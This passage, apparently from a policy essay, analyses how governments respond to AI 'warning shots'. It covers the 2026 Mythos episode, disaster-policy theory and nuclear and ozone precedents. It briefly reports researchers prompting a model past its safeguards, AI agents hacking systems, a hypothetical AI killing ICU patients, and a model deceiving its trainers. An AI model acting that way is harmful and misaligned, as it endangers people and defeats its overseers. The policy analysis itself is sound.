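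Both readings are reasonable, since CSIS looked mainly at what companies would do differently and the German Marshall Fund at what officials now believed. But CSIS probably sets its baseline too late, because three of the five agreements it treats as existing practice dated from early May, four weeks after Mythos. The change looks larger when measured against 20 March, though all of it is still voluntary.

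The shorter access period also affects how well anyone could carry out the tests. Chilson had pointed to a recent three-month period in which companies released six models. At that rate, a 90-day review would have kept about six models under examination at any time, and a 30-day review about two. The shorter review may suit a small staff better, but it leaves much less time for each model. CAISI had only 20 to 30 full-time employees, according to the German Marshall Fund, and CISA had shrunk from 3,400 employees to 2,200.

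### The directive ten days later

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the White House, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

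At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national, in any country, could use either model. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone. It complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

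So the administration had created a licence requirement for two AI models just after disclaiming any licensing of AI models. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) described the month as a blur of "zigs and zags". Legally, this is less of a contradiction than it seems, because the order says only that its own section creates no licensing power and doesn't affect any powers Commerce has under other laws. Sacks had worried that voluntary review would turn into licensing, but the licence requirement came through export law, before the voluntary review existed.

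Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains why the letter was unusual. Commerce relied partly on a 2018 law on emerging technologies and partly on a rule about foreign military intelligence. That rule applies to particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter covered foreigners from every country. Commerce had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access. One of Anthropic's customers, with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive set aside.

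Security experts doubted that the discovery justified any of this. The researcher Katie Moussouris called it "the model working as intended" for defensive work, and Alex Stamos, security chief at an AI coding company, said other models could already find such flaws. *The White House Is Ratcheting Up Its War Against Anthropic*, which quotes them both, notes that OpenAI's comparable GPT-5.5 faced no export controls. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company later tested the claim, several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its small and older Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report.

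Anthropic had an interest in that result, but the outside experts had reached a similar view. The best case for the directive is that officials didn't know this on 12 June. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so a way around the safeguards might also have given access to the stronger hacking abilities. A few days' suspension while someone checked could have been sensible. But a ban based on nationality was poorly suited to the danger, because an American criminal could have used the same trick. Officials seem to have chosen it because export law was the tool they had.

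Haste and personal friction also played a part. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), sources said that officials were struggling to keep up with the technology and that personality clashes helped turn a narrow problem into a blunt response. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned on 26 May that without an orderly process, the White House would respond to the next scare with whatever it could "cook up in short order". Trump signed the order a week later, but its process was not due until August, so officials were still improvising on 12 June.

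On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and a share of its computing power for testing.

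### Access in July and the framework in August

The government kept its influence over who could use the strongest models after the export controls ended. When Fable 5 became public again on 1 July, only a set of US organisations approved by the government had regained access to Mythos 5, and Anthropic was still coordinating with officials about adding others at home and abroad. The White House had exercised this kind of control since spring. It had opposed Anthropic's plan to widen access to the original Mythos from roughly 50 companies to 120, partly on security grounds and partly because it feared that government users would run short of computing power.

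OpenAI accepted a similar restriction. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that the government had asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI called this a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. Two weeks earlier, the government had imposed roughly the same restriction on Anthropic by order. Having just seen a competitor lose its newest product overnight, OpenAI may not have felt entirely free to refuse.

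The 60 days allowed for the framework ran out on 1 August. The agencies finalised it that month but had still not published it in September, so outsiders couldn't see what developers had been offered or what they had promised in return. Publishing it would not have revealed everything, because the order makes the tests for covered models classified.

### Who changed, and how fast

"The White House woke up" is a poor description of these months, because different officials changed by very different amounts.

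| Official or office | What changed | When | Stance or measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Bessent, Treasury | Warned bank chiefs, then pressed for faster action | From 7 April | Stance |
| JD Vance, vice president | Went from mocking worries about safety to warning companies about hospitals and water plants | By the end of April | Stance |
| Susie Wiles, chief of staff | Took up AI policy and reopened talks with Anthropic | By 17 April | Stance, mostly private |
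| Kevin Hassett, National Economic Council | Compared model review to drug approval | Early May | Stance, which the order did not follow |
| Sean Cairncross, National Cyber Director | Took charge of the response | By early May | New duties |
| CAISI, Commerce | Signed three testing agreements | Early May | Measure, voluntary |
| Donald Trump, president | Signed the order after postponing it | 2 June | Measure, with little public change of stance |
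| Howard Lutnick, Commerce | Imposed export controls on two models | 12 June | Measure, compulsory, lifted after 18 days |
| Pentagon | Kept its designation of Anthropic while the NSA used Mythos | April and May | Practice changed more than stance |

Beliefs changed within days or weeks, while the order took eight weeks. Lutnick's letter came faster, three days after the release of the models it covered. He could act that quickly because he used powers he already claimed to have and needed only his own signature.

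The Pentagon told contractors to purge Anthropic's products or risk their business with the department, then told them within a month that they could disregard the instruction for now, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). It is hard to tell whether Mythos prompted the change, because Anthropic was also fighting the designation in court at the time.

### Other explanations for the change

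Sacks had left his post in March, before the announcement. The Week's *AI*, a round-up of commentary, lists his departure among three causes of the new policy, along with Mythos and the rules that other countries were starting to write. His absence probably made the order easier to draft, since he had been the strongest advocate of leaving companies alone, and Wiles and Bessent took over some of his role. But his departure can't explain why Bessent summoned the banks on 7 April in particular. Sacks also still had influence, as he showed on 21 May.

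Public opinion was also turning against AI. Nearly twice as many voters viewed it negatively as positively, according to polling cited by the German Marshall Fund, and midterm elections were due in November. Days before the cancelled signing, the Trump ally Steve Bannon and more than 60 others urged the president to make testing compulsory. Those pressures may have helped to revive the order after 21 May, but they don't explain its contents. The order doesn't address voters' worries about jobs and the energy costs of datacentres, and it makes testing voluntary, although Bannon's group had asked for compulsory tests.

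Foreign regulation looks like the weakest of the three causes. It hardly comes up in the reporting on what officials said in private, which focuses on banks, power grids and water systems.

Hostility to Anthropic might explain the June directive better than Mythos does. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes speculation that the government had singled the company out, given its earlier blacklisting by the Pentagon. The later request to OpenAI counts against this, because it suggests officials were worried about a type of model and not only one company. Still, the government treated Anthropic more harshly by giving it an order rather than a request. Officials who had spent two months worrying about Mythos were probably also quicker to believe the worst about its successor. Steven's scenario assumes that an early shock primes a government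 in this way. This case gives the idea some support, but the government's earlier quarrel with Anthropic makes it impossible to isolate the effect of Mythos.

Without Mythos, then, the response probably would not have come that spring or focused on hacking. It might well have been weaker if Sacks had still been in office, or if the polls had been good.

### Which steps Mythos passed

The event came in time, at least for the danger it concerned, because officials heard about the model before any comparable one was on general sale, and partners could begin repairs. It also reached people with authority easily. The Treasury secretary acted on the day of the announcement, and the vice president spoke by phone with the companies within weeks at most.

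Officials also took the demonstration as evidence about AI in general rather than about one product. Bessent warned banks that similar models were coming, and the order sets a threshold for any developer's model. But their view of the danger was narrow. They saw a weapon that others might use, as did the specialists in the AI Risk Barometer survey, and little in their response up to the end of June concerned a model acting against its own developers.

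The process stalled because officials couldn't agree. Bessent and Wiles wanted a voluntary framework, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reportedly thought that it didn't go far enough, and Sacks wanted less. The order needed only the president's signature, so the decision depended on him. His view of AI had changed less than the views of the people around him, and he heard the last objection on the morning of the ceremony. Yudkowsky's fire alarm would have made it embarrassing to object at that point, but Sacks wasn't embarrassed. He had already said on a podcast that people were treating Mythos like "some existential threat" and that he didn't think it was one.

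A measure did follow the stall, but agreement required letting developers refuse the review and cutting its length to a third of what was first proposed. The much stronger measure of 12 June depended on a new model, Amazon's report and an old quarrel as well as on Mythos Preview.

The measures' record on durability up to August is mixed. The order stayed in force and produced a framework, though an unpublished one. The testing agreements and the limits on access continued mainly because companies cooperated. Only the export controls forced a developer to do anything, and Commerce withdrew them in less than three weeks.

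## Accidents and attacks: when harm changes policy

Claude Mythos Preview alarmed officials without injuring anyone. Some scenarios rely instead on an accident or attack, such as the hospital deaths that lead to a testing law in Steven's story. But many real disasters change no laws, and political scientists have spent decades trying to explain why some do.

### Problems, proposals and politics

The political scientist John Kingdon argued in the 1980s that three "streams" run largely independently through a government. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as a problem they should fix, perhaps because of a disaster or worrying statistics. In the proposal stream, experts, legislative staff and lobbyists work out measures, often years before anyone wants them. The politics stream consists of elections, the public mood and pressure from interest groups. A policy window is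 a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide.

An accident directly supplies only the problem. Suppose an AI agent disables a regional hospital network for three days. A senator who already has a bill on reporting such failures can present it that week as the answer. If nobody has written a bill, staff will need months to draft one, and by then newspapers will have stopped covering the failure. Even a finished bill may fail if hospitals and AI companies both lobby against it. Kingdon used the term "policy entrepreneurs" for people who connect problems with solutions and political support. Many of them start with a solution and wait for a problem that fits it.

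Reagan's question about *WarGames* fits this pattern because the NSA already wanted a directive on computer security. Steven's testing law also fits because the bill already existed. The window for the 2026 order on AI nearly closed on 21 May, when a phone call from David Sacks changed the politics but not the problem or the proposal.

The three streams are better for describing a decision than for predicting one. If no law follows a disaster, an analyst can always say that the politics were unfavourable. The idea is more useful if someone lists, before a disaster, the proposals that are ready and the people prepared to push them.

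### What Birkland compared

Researchers use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, harmful event that draws the attention of officials and the public at the same time. The encyclopedia article *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* says such events can reveal possible future harms as well as present ones, so the term also covers many warning shots. *After Disaster* (Birkland, 1997) compares the political results of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States.

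In the book's model, as summarised in lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, the attention a disaster attracts depends on media coverage, the damage and deaths, how widely the harm extends, how many people mobilise to discuss it, and their attitudes towards existing policy. The model fits earthquakes better than hurricanes, because earthquakes involve more politics. Seismologists and engineers had a federal programme to defend and improve, which aimed to reduce earthquake damage. Fewer experts were organised around hurricanes, so a hurricane was less likely to start an argument about policy.

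Birkland also studied testimony to congressional committees. Witnesses who discussed a specific earthquake talked mainly about disaster relief, while those with no specific earthquake in mind talked mainly about the programme for reducing future damage. Hurricane witnesses mostly discussed relief whether or not they had a specific hurricane in mind. Similarly, if an AI accident causes a blackout, legislators may well spend their hearings on compensation and on how quickly the power came back, rather than on AI.

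The clearest success among these cases is the *Exxon Valdez*, a tanker that ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. The oil itself killed no people, but television viewers could see it on the beaches. Birkland concludes that outrage over the visible damage ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill legislation. The Oil Pollution Act became law about 17 months after the spill, in August 1990. Congress had already been debating bills of this kind, so the spill removed an obstacle to an existing measure.

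In Birkland's view, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had less concrete results. Its effects were intangible, and people had already taken sides on nuclear power. AI is more like nuclear power than oil spills in this respect, because its supporters and opponents also have positions to defend before any accident. The comparison is limited, though, because Congress has routines for hurricanes, which return every year, while a serious AI accident might not fit any committee's routine.

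### Eight tests for an AI incident

Policy research on disasters doesn't cover AI directly. In 2026, advocates of an immediate halt to frontier AI development published a checklist for judging whether a warning shot would lead to effective action. It has eight criteria:

- **Likely:** the event is plausible, given what people know now.
- **Timely:** it happens while governments can still prevent the larger danger.
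- **Visceral:** it makes a strong impression.
- **Sudden:** the effects arrive over a short period, before people get used to them.
- **Unexpected:** the audience had not already predicted it.
- **Attributed to AI:** people believe that AI caused it, whether or not they are right.
- **Backlash:** it makes people hostile to further AI development instead of enthusiastic about it.
- **Response available:** a well-formed policy exists and has well-placed advocates.

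The advocates grade several kinds of event as pass, uncertain or fail on every criterion except the last, which they omit because it depends more on preparation than on the event. Some of the other criteria conflict. If experts consider an event likely, it will surprise only people who haven't been listening to them. Guest's worry that the most alarming events will come late also applies, since more visceral events will often be less timely.

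A pandemic that someone created with AI would be visceral, sudden and unexpected. The advocates consider it plausible because current models already make it possible for more people to work on dangerous pathogens. But it might come too late, since a severe outbreak could exhaust governments while hardly slowing AI companies. Attribution is a bigger weakness, because scientists would have to establish both where the pathogen came from and that AI had made a difference, and they still disagree about the origin of COVID-19.

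The best evidence might be in an AI company's chat records, but the company may not have kept them, or could prefer to hide the misuse. A careful attacker could also divide the work among several accounts and models, or use a downloaded model that nobody monitors. Even clear proof might not cause a backlash, because governments would want AI's help with vaccines and monitoring. If Anyone Builds It imagines AI companies arguing after such an attack that they must be allowed to rush ahead with AI for pandemic defence.

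Military uses of AI are less likely to serve as wake-up moments. In 2017, the US military began developing Maven, a system that uses AI to find targets in large amounts of sensor data. About 80,000 personnel now use it. Adding language models reportedly made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. Officers have watched these changes happen in stages, much of the work is secret, and it helps their own side, so little about it is sudden and there is almost no reason for a backlash.

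Footage of armed robots confronting people would be far more visceral. But when Ukrainian forces captured a position using only unmanned machines in April 2026, the world treated it as defence-industry news. The advocates think the shock might come when a wealthy democracy uses such machines against a crowd of its own citizens. Even then, people might blame the police or the manufacturer rather than the companies that develop the underlying AI. In war, people may want more robots if they see them taking losses in place of soldiers.

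The checklist also covers a leap in drone software, since AI will probably surpass people at writing code before it surpasses them at designing hardware. If one upgraded drone defeated ten ordinary ones in a test, the result could easily alarm a defence ministry, but the ministry would most likely respond by buying the software. Any hostility would probably come from countries that knew they had fallen behind.

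Attacks on infrastructure rate highest for likelihood and attribution. Hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians in 2015, long before capable AI agents existed. In 2025 Anthropic disrupted a hacking operation carried out mostly by its own model. The advocates think AI will almost certainly assist the next attack on critical infrastructure, and investigators can sometimes recognise an AI agent by how fast it writes code. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, AI's involvement was clear.

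Such attacks can provoke a visceral reaction if they interrupt daily life. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States. They never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut it down, and drivers queued for petrol. The Ukrainian attack was more sophisticated, yet it made little lasting impression outside the security profession. Cyberattacks have weaknesses as wake-up moments, because people expect them, may get used to them, and will probably respond by demanding better defences, including AI ones. If a hostile state carried out the attack during a crisis, people would direct most of their anger at that state.

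The Colonial case also shows how a measure can appear to result from an incident that didn't cause it. President Biden signed an order on cybersecurity five days after the pipeline shut down, but officials had been drafting it for months in response to the earlier hack of the software company SolarWinds.

The advocates conclude that there may well be no warning shot that produces an appropriate response. They based their grades on their own judgement, not on a measured record of past events. They also want governments to halt frontier development now, which gives them a reason to grade warning shots strictly. Their bar is so high that the June 2026 order on hacking tests would count as a failure, because it did nothing to restrain development.

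An event can be a wake-up moment without causing a backlash. By that looser standard, the drone demonstration looks like one of the most promising events on the list, and the pandemic looks like one of the less reliable ones, because officials might never learn that AI was involved.

### Three Mile Island: reform at home

A separate comparison of historical warning shots identifies five conditions that favour international agreements after such events: an institution that can already convene governments and draft a treaty, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, aligned political incentives, and a solution ready to use. Three of its cases have good official records or well-established dates.

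| Event | What followed | Date | Time from event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 28 March 1979 | Presidential commission reports | 30 October 1979 | 7 months |
| | Industry founds a safety institute | December 1979 | About 9 months |
| Chernobyl, 26 April 1986 | International board orders draft treaties | 21 May 1986 | 25 days |
| | Experts finish both drafts | 15 August 1986 | 111 days |
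| | Governments adopt both treaties | 26 September 1986 | 153 days |
| | Notification treaty takes effect | 27 October 1986 | 184 days |
| | Treaty on reactor safety takes effect | October 1996 | 10½ years |
| Ozone hole, published 16 May 1985 | Governments adopt a framework treaty | 22 March 1985 | 55 days before |
| | Governments agree on cuts in Montreal | 16 September 1987 | 28 months |

At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open while control room instruments showed it as closed. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. About 140,000 people left the area. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses US reactors, reports in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* that the physical harm was tiny. The two million people nearby received an average extra dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from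 a chest X-ray.

Fear of what might have happened at Three Mile Island was enough to change the nuclear industry. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) sent its final report to the White House seven months after the accident. Plant owners set up their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, within nine months, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*. The government required better operator training, emergency drills and immediate reports of serious events. It also expanded a scheme, first authorised in 1977, that places resident inspectors at each plant.

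The NRC calls these changes "sweeping", while Birkland found the results less concrete than those of the *Exxon Valdez* spill. Both can be right, because Birkland focused on the political agenda and Congress, where the parties to the nuclear debate stayed divided, while the regulator could rewrite its requirements under powers it already had. An agency with existing authority can therefore introduce new measures after an accident even if the legislature can't agree, much as the Commerce Department did with its export controls in June 2026.

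No treaty followed, although foreign governments asked for information and several sent observers. No significant radiation crossed a border, and the accident exposed faults that the United States could correct by itself. Its main international effect was the work on guidelines for nuclear emergencies that followed in the early 1980s, and Chernobyl soon gave governments a reason to use those guidelines.

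### Chernobyl: a fast treaty and a slow one

The explosion at Chernobyl spread radioactive material across Europe. The Soviet Union initially kept quiet, and workers at a Swedish plant detected the radiation two days after the explosion. This revealed a gap in international law, as no general treaty required a government to warn its neighbours.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body to which both Cold War blocs belonged, could start work on new treaties at once. Its board ordered drafts of two treaties 25 days after the Chernobyl explosion. IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) records that experts from 62 states, including the United States, the Soviet Union, Iran, Iraq and Israel, met in Vienna on 21 July. They adopted both texts by consensus on 15 August.

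They started from guidelines on emergency assistance and on exchanging information about radioactive releases, which the IAEA had produced in 1983 and 1984, according to *International Atomic Energy Agency* (2017), the online version of a note that accompanied the treaties in a law journal. Governments could have adopted the treaties even sooner. The drafts were ready 40 days before the special session, which the IAEA had scheduled just before its annual conference for practical reasons.

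One treaty requires a government to report an accident that could send dangerous radiation into another country, and the other organises help. The notification treaty took effect 31 days after its adoption because only three states had to consent. It now has 136 parties, including four international organisations, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

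Governments agreed to the treaties quickly partly because the treaties demanded little. Neither required any country to make its reactors safer. Some governments complained that a state could still delay its warning while it decided whether radiation would cross a border. States can choose whether to report other accidents, including those with nuclear weapons, although the five nuclear powers said they would report them.

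A treaty on safety took much longer. Before Chernobyl, no group of states had seriously tried to make international safety standards compulsory, so negotiators had no agreed text to start from. Germany's environment minister proposed a convention in 1990, but a conference the following year still held that safety "should be primarily enforced at national levels", according to the IAEA. Experts then met seven times before governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994. The convention has no strong sanctions and mainly requires its parties to report on their own safety work and let other parties review it.

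### The ozone hole: a treaty before the shock

The ozone case began with a 1974 theory by the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland that CFCs, chemicals then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, without waiting for a disaster. Industry resisted wider limits for years.

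In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which the UN Environment Programme had spent years preparing. The convention committed them to little beyond research and cooperation, but it gave them a forum in which to negotiate cuts. Two months later British scientists reported severe seasonal ozone loss over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987 and required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the late 1990s. Governments later tightened this to a complete phase-out, and every country eventually joined.

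The ozone hole, often described as the shock that produced the Montreal Protocol, made the problem more urgent, but governments signed before scientists had proved that CFCs caused it. The strongest evidence, from research flights over Antarctica, came out weeks later. Substitutes for CFCs were also less ready than some accounts suggest. DuPont, the largest producer, supported international limits from 1986 but still needed years to bring many substitutes to market, and the expectation of a rule helped to create them.

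Of the three cases, this one best supports the hope that governments can respond to evidence of a future harm. It is also the least like a wake-up moment, because the forum existed before the discovery, the agreed cuts came more than two years after it, and the strictest limits came even later.

### Comparing the two sets of conditions

The AI checklist and the treaty conditions agree that people need to know what caused the event and that someone needs a usable response. They differ mainly because they define success differently. The checklist looks for restraint on AI development, so it asks about backlash. The treaty comparison looks for agreements between states, so it asks about harm across borders and a suitable institution. Applying both to the historical cases gives a rough picture:

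| Condition | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Ozone hole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | Yes | Yes | The discovery was, the loss was not |
| Visceral | Frightening, little physical harm | Yes | Striking images, no visible victims |
| Clear cause | Yes | Yes | Strong theory, proof after signing |
| Harm across borders | No | Yes | Yes |
| Institution ready | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Response ready | For domestic rules | For notification, not for safety | Forum ready, substitutes partly |
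| Result | Domestic reform | Two narrow treaties, a broader one later | A treaty that governments kept strengthening |

The ozone hole scores lowest on suddenness and visible harm but led to the strongest treaty. Suddenness and visible harm may help to get attention, but they can't be necessary for a lasting measure. Three Mile Island meets most of the AI checklist and led to strict domestic rules, so the lack of a treaty is weak evidence against the checklist.

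Cases like these can show that something is possible or refute a claim that some condition is always necessary, but they can't show how much each condition matters. Five conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and four or five famous cases cover only a few of them. The comparison also leaves out the many forgotten incidents, because it used well-documented events that people already cite in debates about AI. Political alignment poses the same difficulty as Dahl's receptive leaders, since it is easy to find after governments have agreed. Some treaties, such as those on Antarctica and outer space, came about without a major disaster.

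Chernobyl offers better evidence on whether readiness matters more than severity, because a single accident led to treaties at very different speeds. Governments adopted rules on notification, for which guidelines already existed, in five months. They took eight years to adopt rules on reactor safety, for which they had no agreed basis. The accident's severity can't explain that gap, but the difficulty of the commitments might, because promising to notify other countries is much easier than accepting foreign scrutiny of a power station. Easier measures also tend to be the ones that officials have prepared, so the case doesn't fully separate readiness from difficulty.

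The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan shows that readiness isn't enough either. Although it received the same top rating as Chernobyl on the international accident scale, and the world had more nuclear institutions and treaties than in 1986, governments agreed only on a non-binding action plan. Less radiation reached other countries, and the treaties after Chernobyl had already filled the most obvious gaps. Yet Germany, which suffered no harm from the accident, responded within four months by deciding to close all its reactors by 2022. The decision restored a phase-out that Germany had first made law in 2002 and had postponed only the previous autumn.

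Severity probably helps determine whether an incident creates an opportunity for new policy, while readiness has more influence over which measure passes. This explains how a minor accident can have large effects and a terrible one can lead to a poor law. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that an incident makes action easier because officials are then being asked to respond to a demonstrated failure rather than prevent a hypothetical danger. But they also have to know which failure the incident demonstrated. If an AI agent caused a blackout, officials could blame the model, the company that deployed it, the person who gave it instructions or the utility's old software, and each would call for a different rule.

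AI has no close equivalent of the IAEA of 1986, which had experience in drafting treaties and technical staff whom rival governments trusted. Advocates of a halt have written a detailed international agreement, but no major government sponsors it. The most readily available measures in the United States are hacking tests, patching programmes and export controls. If a serious accident happened soon, officials would probably use those, even if the accident had little to do with hacking or foreign users.

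## Slow reactions and no reaction

Most AI scenarios assume that a frightening enough event will change a government's stance. Some critics doubt this because governments have failed to learn even from disasters. Others expect AI to change society slowly enough for ordinary regulators to keep up, so little would suddenly alarm officials. A few people who are very worried about AI think concern will keep growing even if nothing dramatic happens.

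### The pandemic as a practice run

In early 2021 Nate Soares, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advised people worried about AI to work on pandemic policy first. COVID-19 had just given governments an enormous warning about dangerous biology, so their response would show what a warning about AI might achieve. In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (So8res, 2022), he concluded that the pandemic policy efforts had achieved "approximately nothing".

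Soares's test case was gain-of-function research, experiments that give a pathogen new abilities such as spreading more easily. Governments fund much of it, so they could stop a lot of it by withdrawing the money. Soares thinks its only real supporters are a few researchers who find it interesting. AI has a vast industry behind it, and the case for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract. He reasons that if governments can't stop funding this research after millions of deaths, they won't take the harder step of restricting AI after a smaller disaster. A proposed $30 billion for pandemic preparedness was also dropped from President Biden's Build Back Better bill.

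Soares considers two reasons for hope. One is that AI may need only modest and imprecise help from governments, a view he says he doesn't understand. The other is that the sensible advisers may have been too junior in 2021 and will have more influence next time. He has some sympathy for the second, but he wants its supporters to explain why sensible advisers would be so much more influential in 2041.

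Aschenbrenner uses the same pandemic to predict a huge government response to AI. The two accounts are compatible, because governments responded to COVID-19 on a huge scale and then did little about the next pandemic. They responded much better to harm in progress than to what it implied about the future. A wake-up moment about AI usually requires a response to what the event implies about the future, because the event matters mainly as a sign of something worse.

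The US government has twice taken roughly the measure Soares wanted on gain-of-function research, but the timing is odder than Soares's argument suggests. In October 2014, the White House paused new federal funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS in response to a summer of minor accidents at government laboratories. The accidents, which included the discovery of forgotten vials of smallpox, killed nobody. The pause lasted until December 2017. President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in May 2025, more than five years after COVID-19 appeared.

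The amount of harm clearly didn't determine how quickly governments reacted. In 2014 nobody disputed that the laboratories had made mistakes, whereas the origin of COVID-19 became a partisan argument. This weakens the claim that governments can't act on warnings, but it isn't very encouraging about AI, because people may also dispute the cause of an AI accident.

### Deaths without a lesson

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development are also tired of hearing that a disaster will win support for one. One of them imagines an AI that runs intensive-care equipment and kills several thousand patients because it has decided that this would minimise costs and suffering. The deaths are reported one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty firmware update, and a bereaved family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have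 stopped following the story, and the rest are arguing about end-of-life care. When something similar happens later, the public is less alarmed because it has heard such a story before.

In Steven's scenario, four such deaths were enough to get a federal law passed, but investigators had a clear record of the model's reasoning and Congress had a bill ready. The campaigner's version has about a thousand times as many deaths, but no such record and no bill ready.

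On this view, a warning works only if people already know what would confirm that AI is dangerous, can recognise it quickly when it happens, and know what to do next, so most of the preparation has to come before the event. The release of ChatGPT persuaded this campaigner to change careers, because years of studying language had left them with firm views about what a talking computer would imply. Others saw the same chatbot and were merely impressed. Even specialists can fail to recognise a warning they described in advance. Many had said that a model deceiving its trainers would be a reason to stop everything, but when an Anthropic experiment produced something close to it, they argued about whether it counted.

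This is a more convincing account of failure than one in which officials are simply foolish. But it is mainly about the public, and officials can sometimes act without the public's understanding. Bessent called in the banks on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, when hardly any voters could have heard of it. Government investigators could also tell a cabinet what happened in the hospitals before newspapers worked it out.

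Advocates should press their case all the time if opinion moves steadily. If it moves in bursts, they should also preserve some credibility and have finished proposals ready, because a demand that sounds extreme in an ordinary month may sound reasonable in the week after an accident.

### Is one failure enough?

Several people who later worked on *AI 2027* replied to Soares in 2022. One of them, Kokotajlo, wrote that he had heard only one viable counterargument. Governments are large and inconsistent, so a government can be bad at one task and good at a harder one, and COVID-19 is a single example. He suggested that this left perhaps a 10% hope that governments would behave sanely on AI, and asked for the best cases of governments handling something at least as difficult.

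Eli Lifland estimated how likely it is that a warning shot would help avert disaster. He gave a 75% chance that at least one warning shot would occur, 50% that people working on AI safety would have a good plan for it, 35% that they would have the influence to get the plan carried out, and 5% that the plan would then make the difference between disaster and a good future. The product is about 0.66%, which he considered high for any single way of reducing the risk. He thought safety advocates were much more likely to get the plan carried out than the plan was to make that difference.

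Thomas Larsen put the chance of a warning shot below 10%, but thought that if one came, society had an 80% chance of becoming more cautious and spending more on making AI safe. Lifland's estimate of 75% is probably higher because it included events that scared people about AI without accurately representing the main danger. Larsen also expected AI researchers to change their minds more easily than governments. Other commenters on Soares's post similarly argued that the natural audience for a warning shot is the handful of companies building the models. If they are right, the companies' response matters most, and a government's failure over COVID-19 is weak evidence of what that response would be.

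Commenters also answered Kokotajlo's request for examples, suggesting the bans on CFCs and chemical weapons and the slow spread of nuclear weapons. One recalled research by the philosopher Anders Sandberg, which apparently found that "things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants to have them". Chemical weapons had limited use against a well-equipped army, and industry could replace CFCs. AI is among the things people most want to have, so by this reasoning it would be among the hardest to ban.

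But gain-of-function research nearly meets it, by Soares's own description, and governments still took years to act. The slow spread of nuclear weapons is a better example for the optimists, because many governments wanted the bomb and most never got one. The United States and the Soviet Union strongly wanted to keep others from getting it and could put pressure on their allies. These were unusual advantages, but limiting the spread was still probably harder than cutting off a few laboratory grants. If so, Kokotajlo is right to counter that failure at an easy task doesn't guarantee failure at a harder one.

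Governments have also acted strongly without first suffering much harm. They spent billions of dollars correcting computer dates before the year 2000. In 1998 NASA, with encouragement from Congress, set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide. These were politically easy cases, since no industry benefited from either danger. Sputnik is a harder case. Americans already knew in 1957 that the Soviet Union had hydrogen bombs and had tested an intercontinental missile, yet the government's spending on science stayed modest. The satellite launched that October injured nobody, but eleven months later Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had roughly tripled.

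Soares could accept all of this. He claims that AI is a harder problem than any governments have managed so far, so a good plan shouldn't depend on a government doing better than any government ever has. Mixed performance on easier problems doesn't refute that, though it does count against reading one failure as proof that officials will do nothing.

### More like electricity

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that the kind of emergency in these scenarios will happen. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. They divide the process into four stages, each with its own speed limit: researchers invent new methods, developers build products, people decide to use them, and use spreads through the economy. A laboratory may double a model's ability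 in a month, but a hospital still has to test any product built on it, train its staff and satisfy a regulator.

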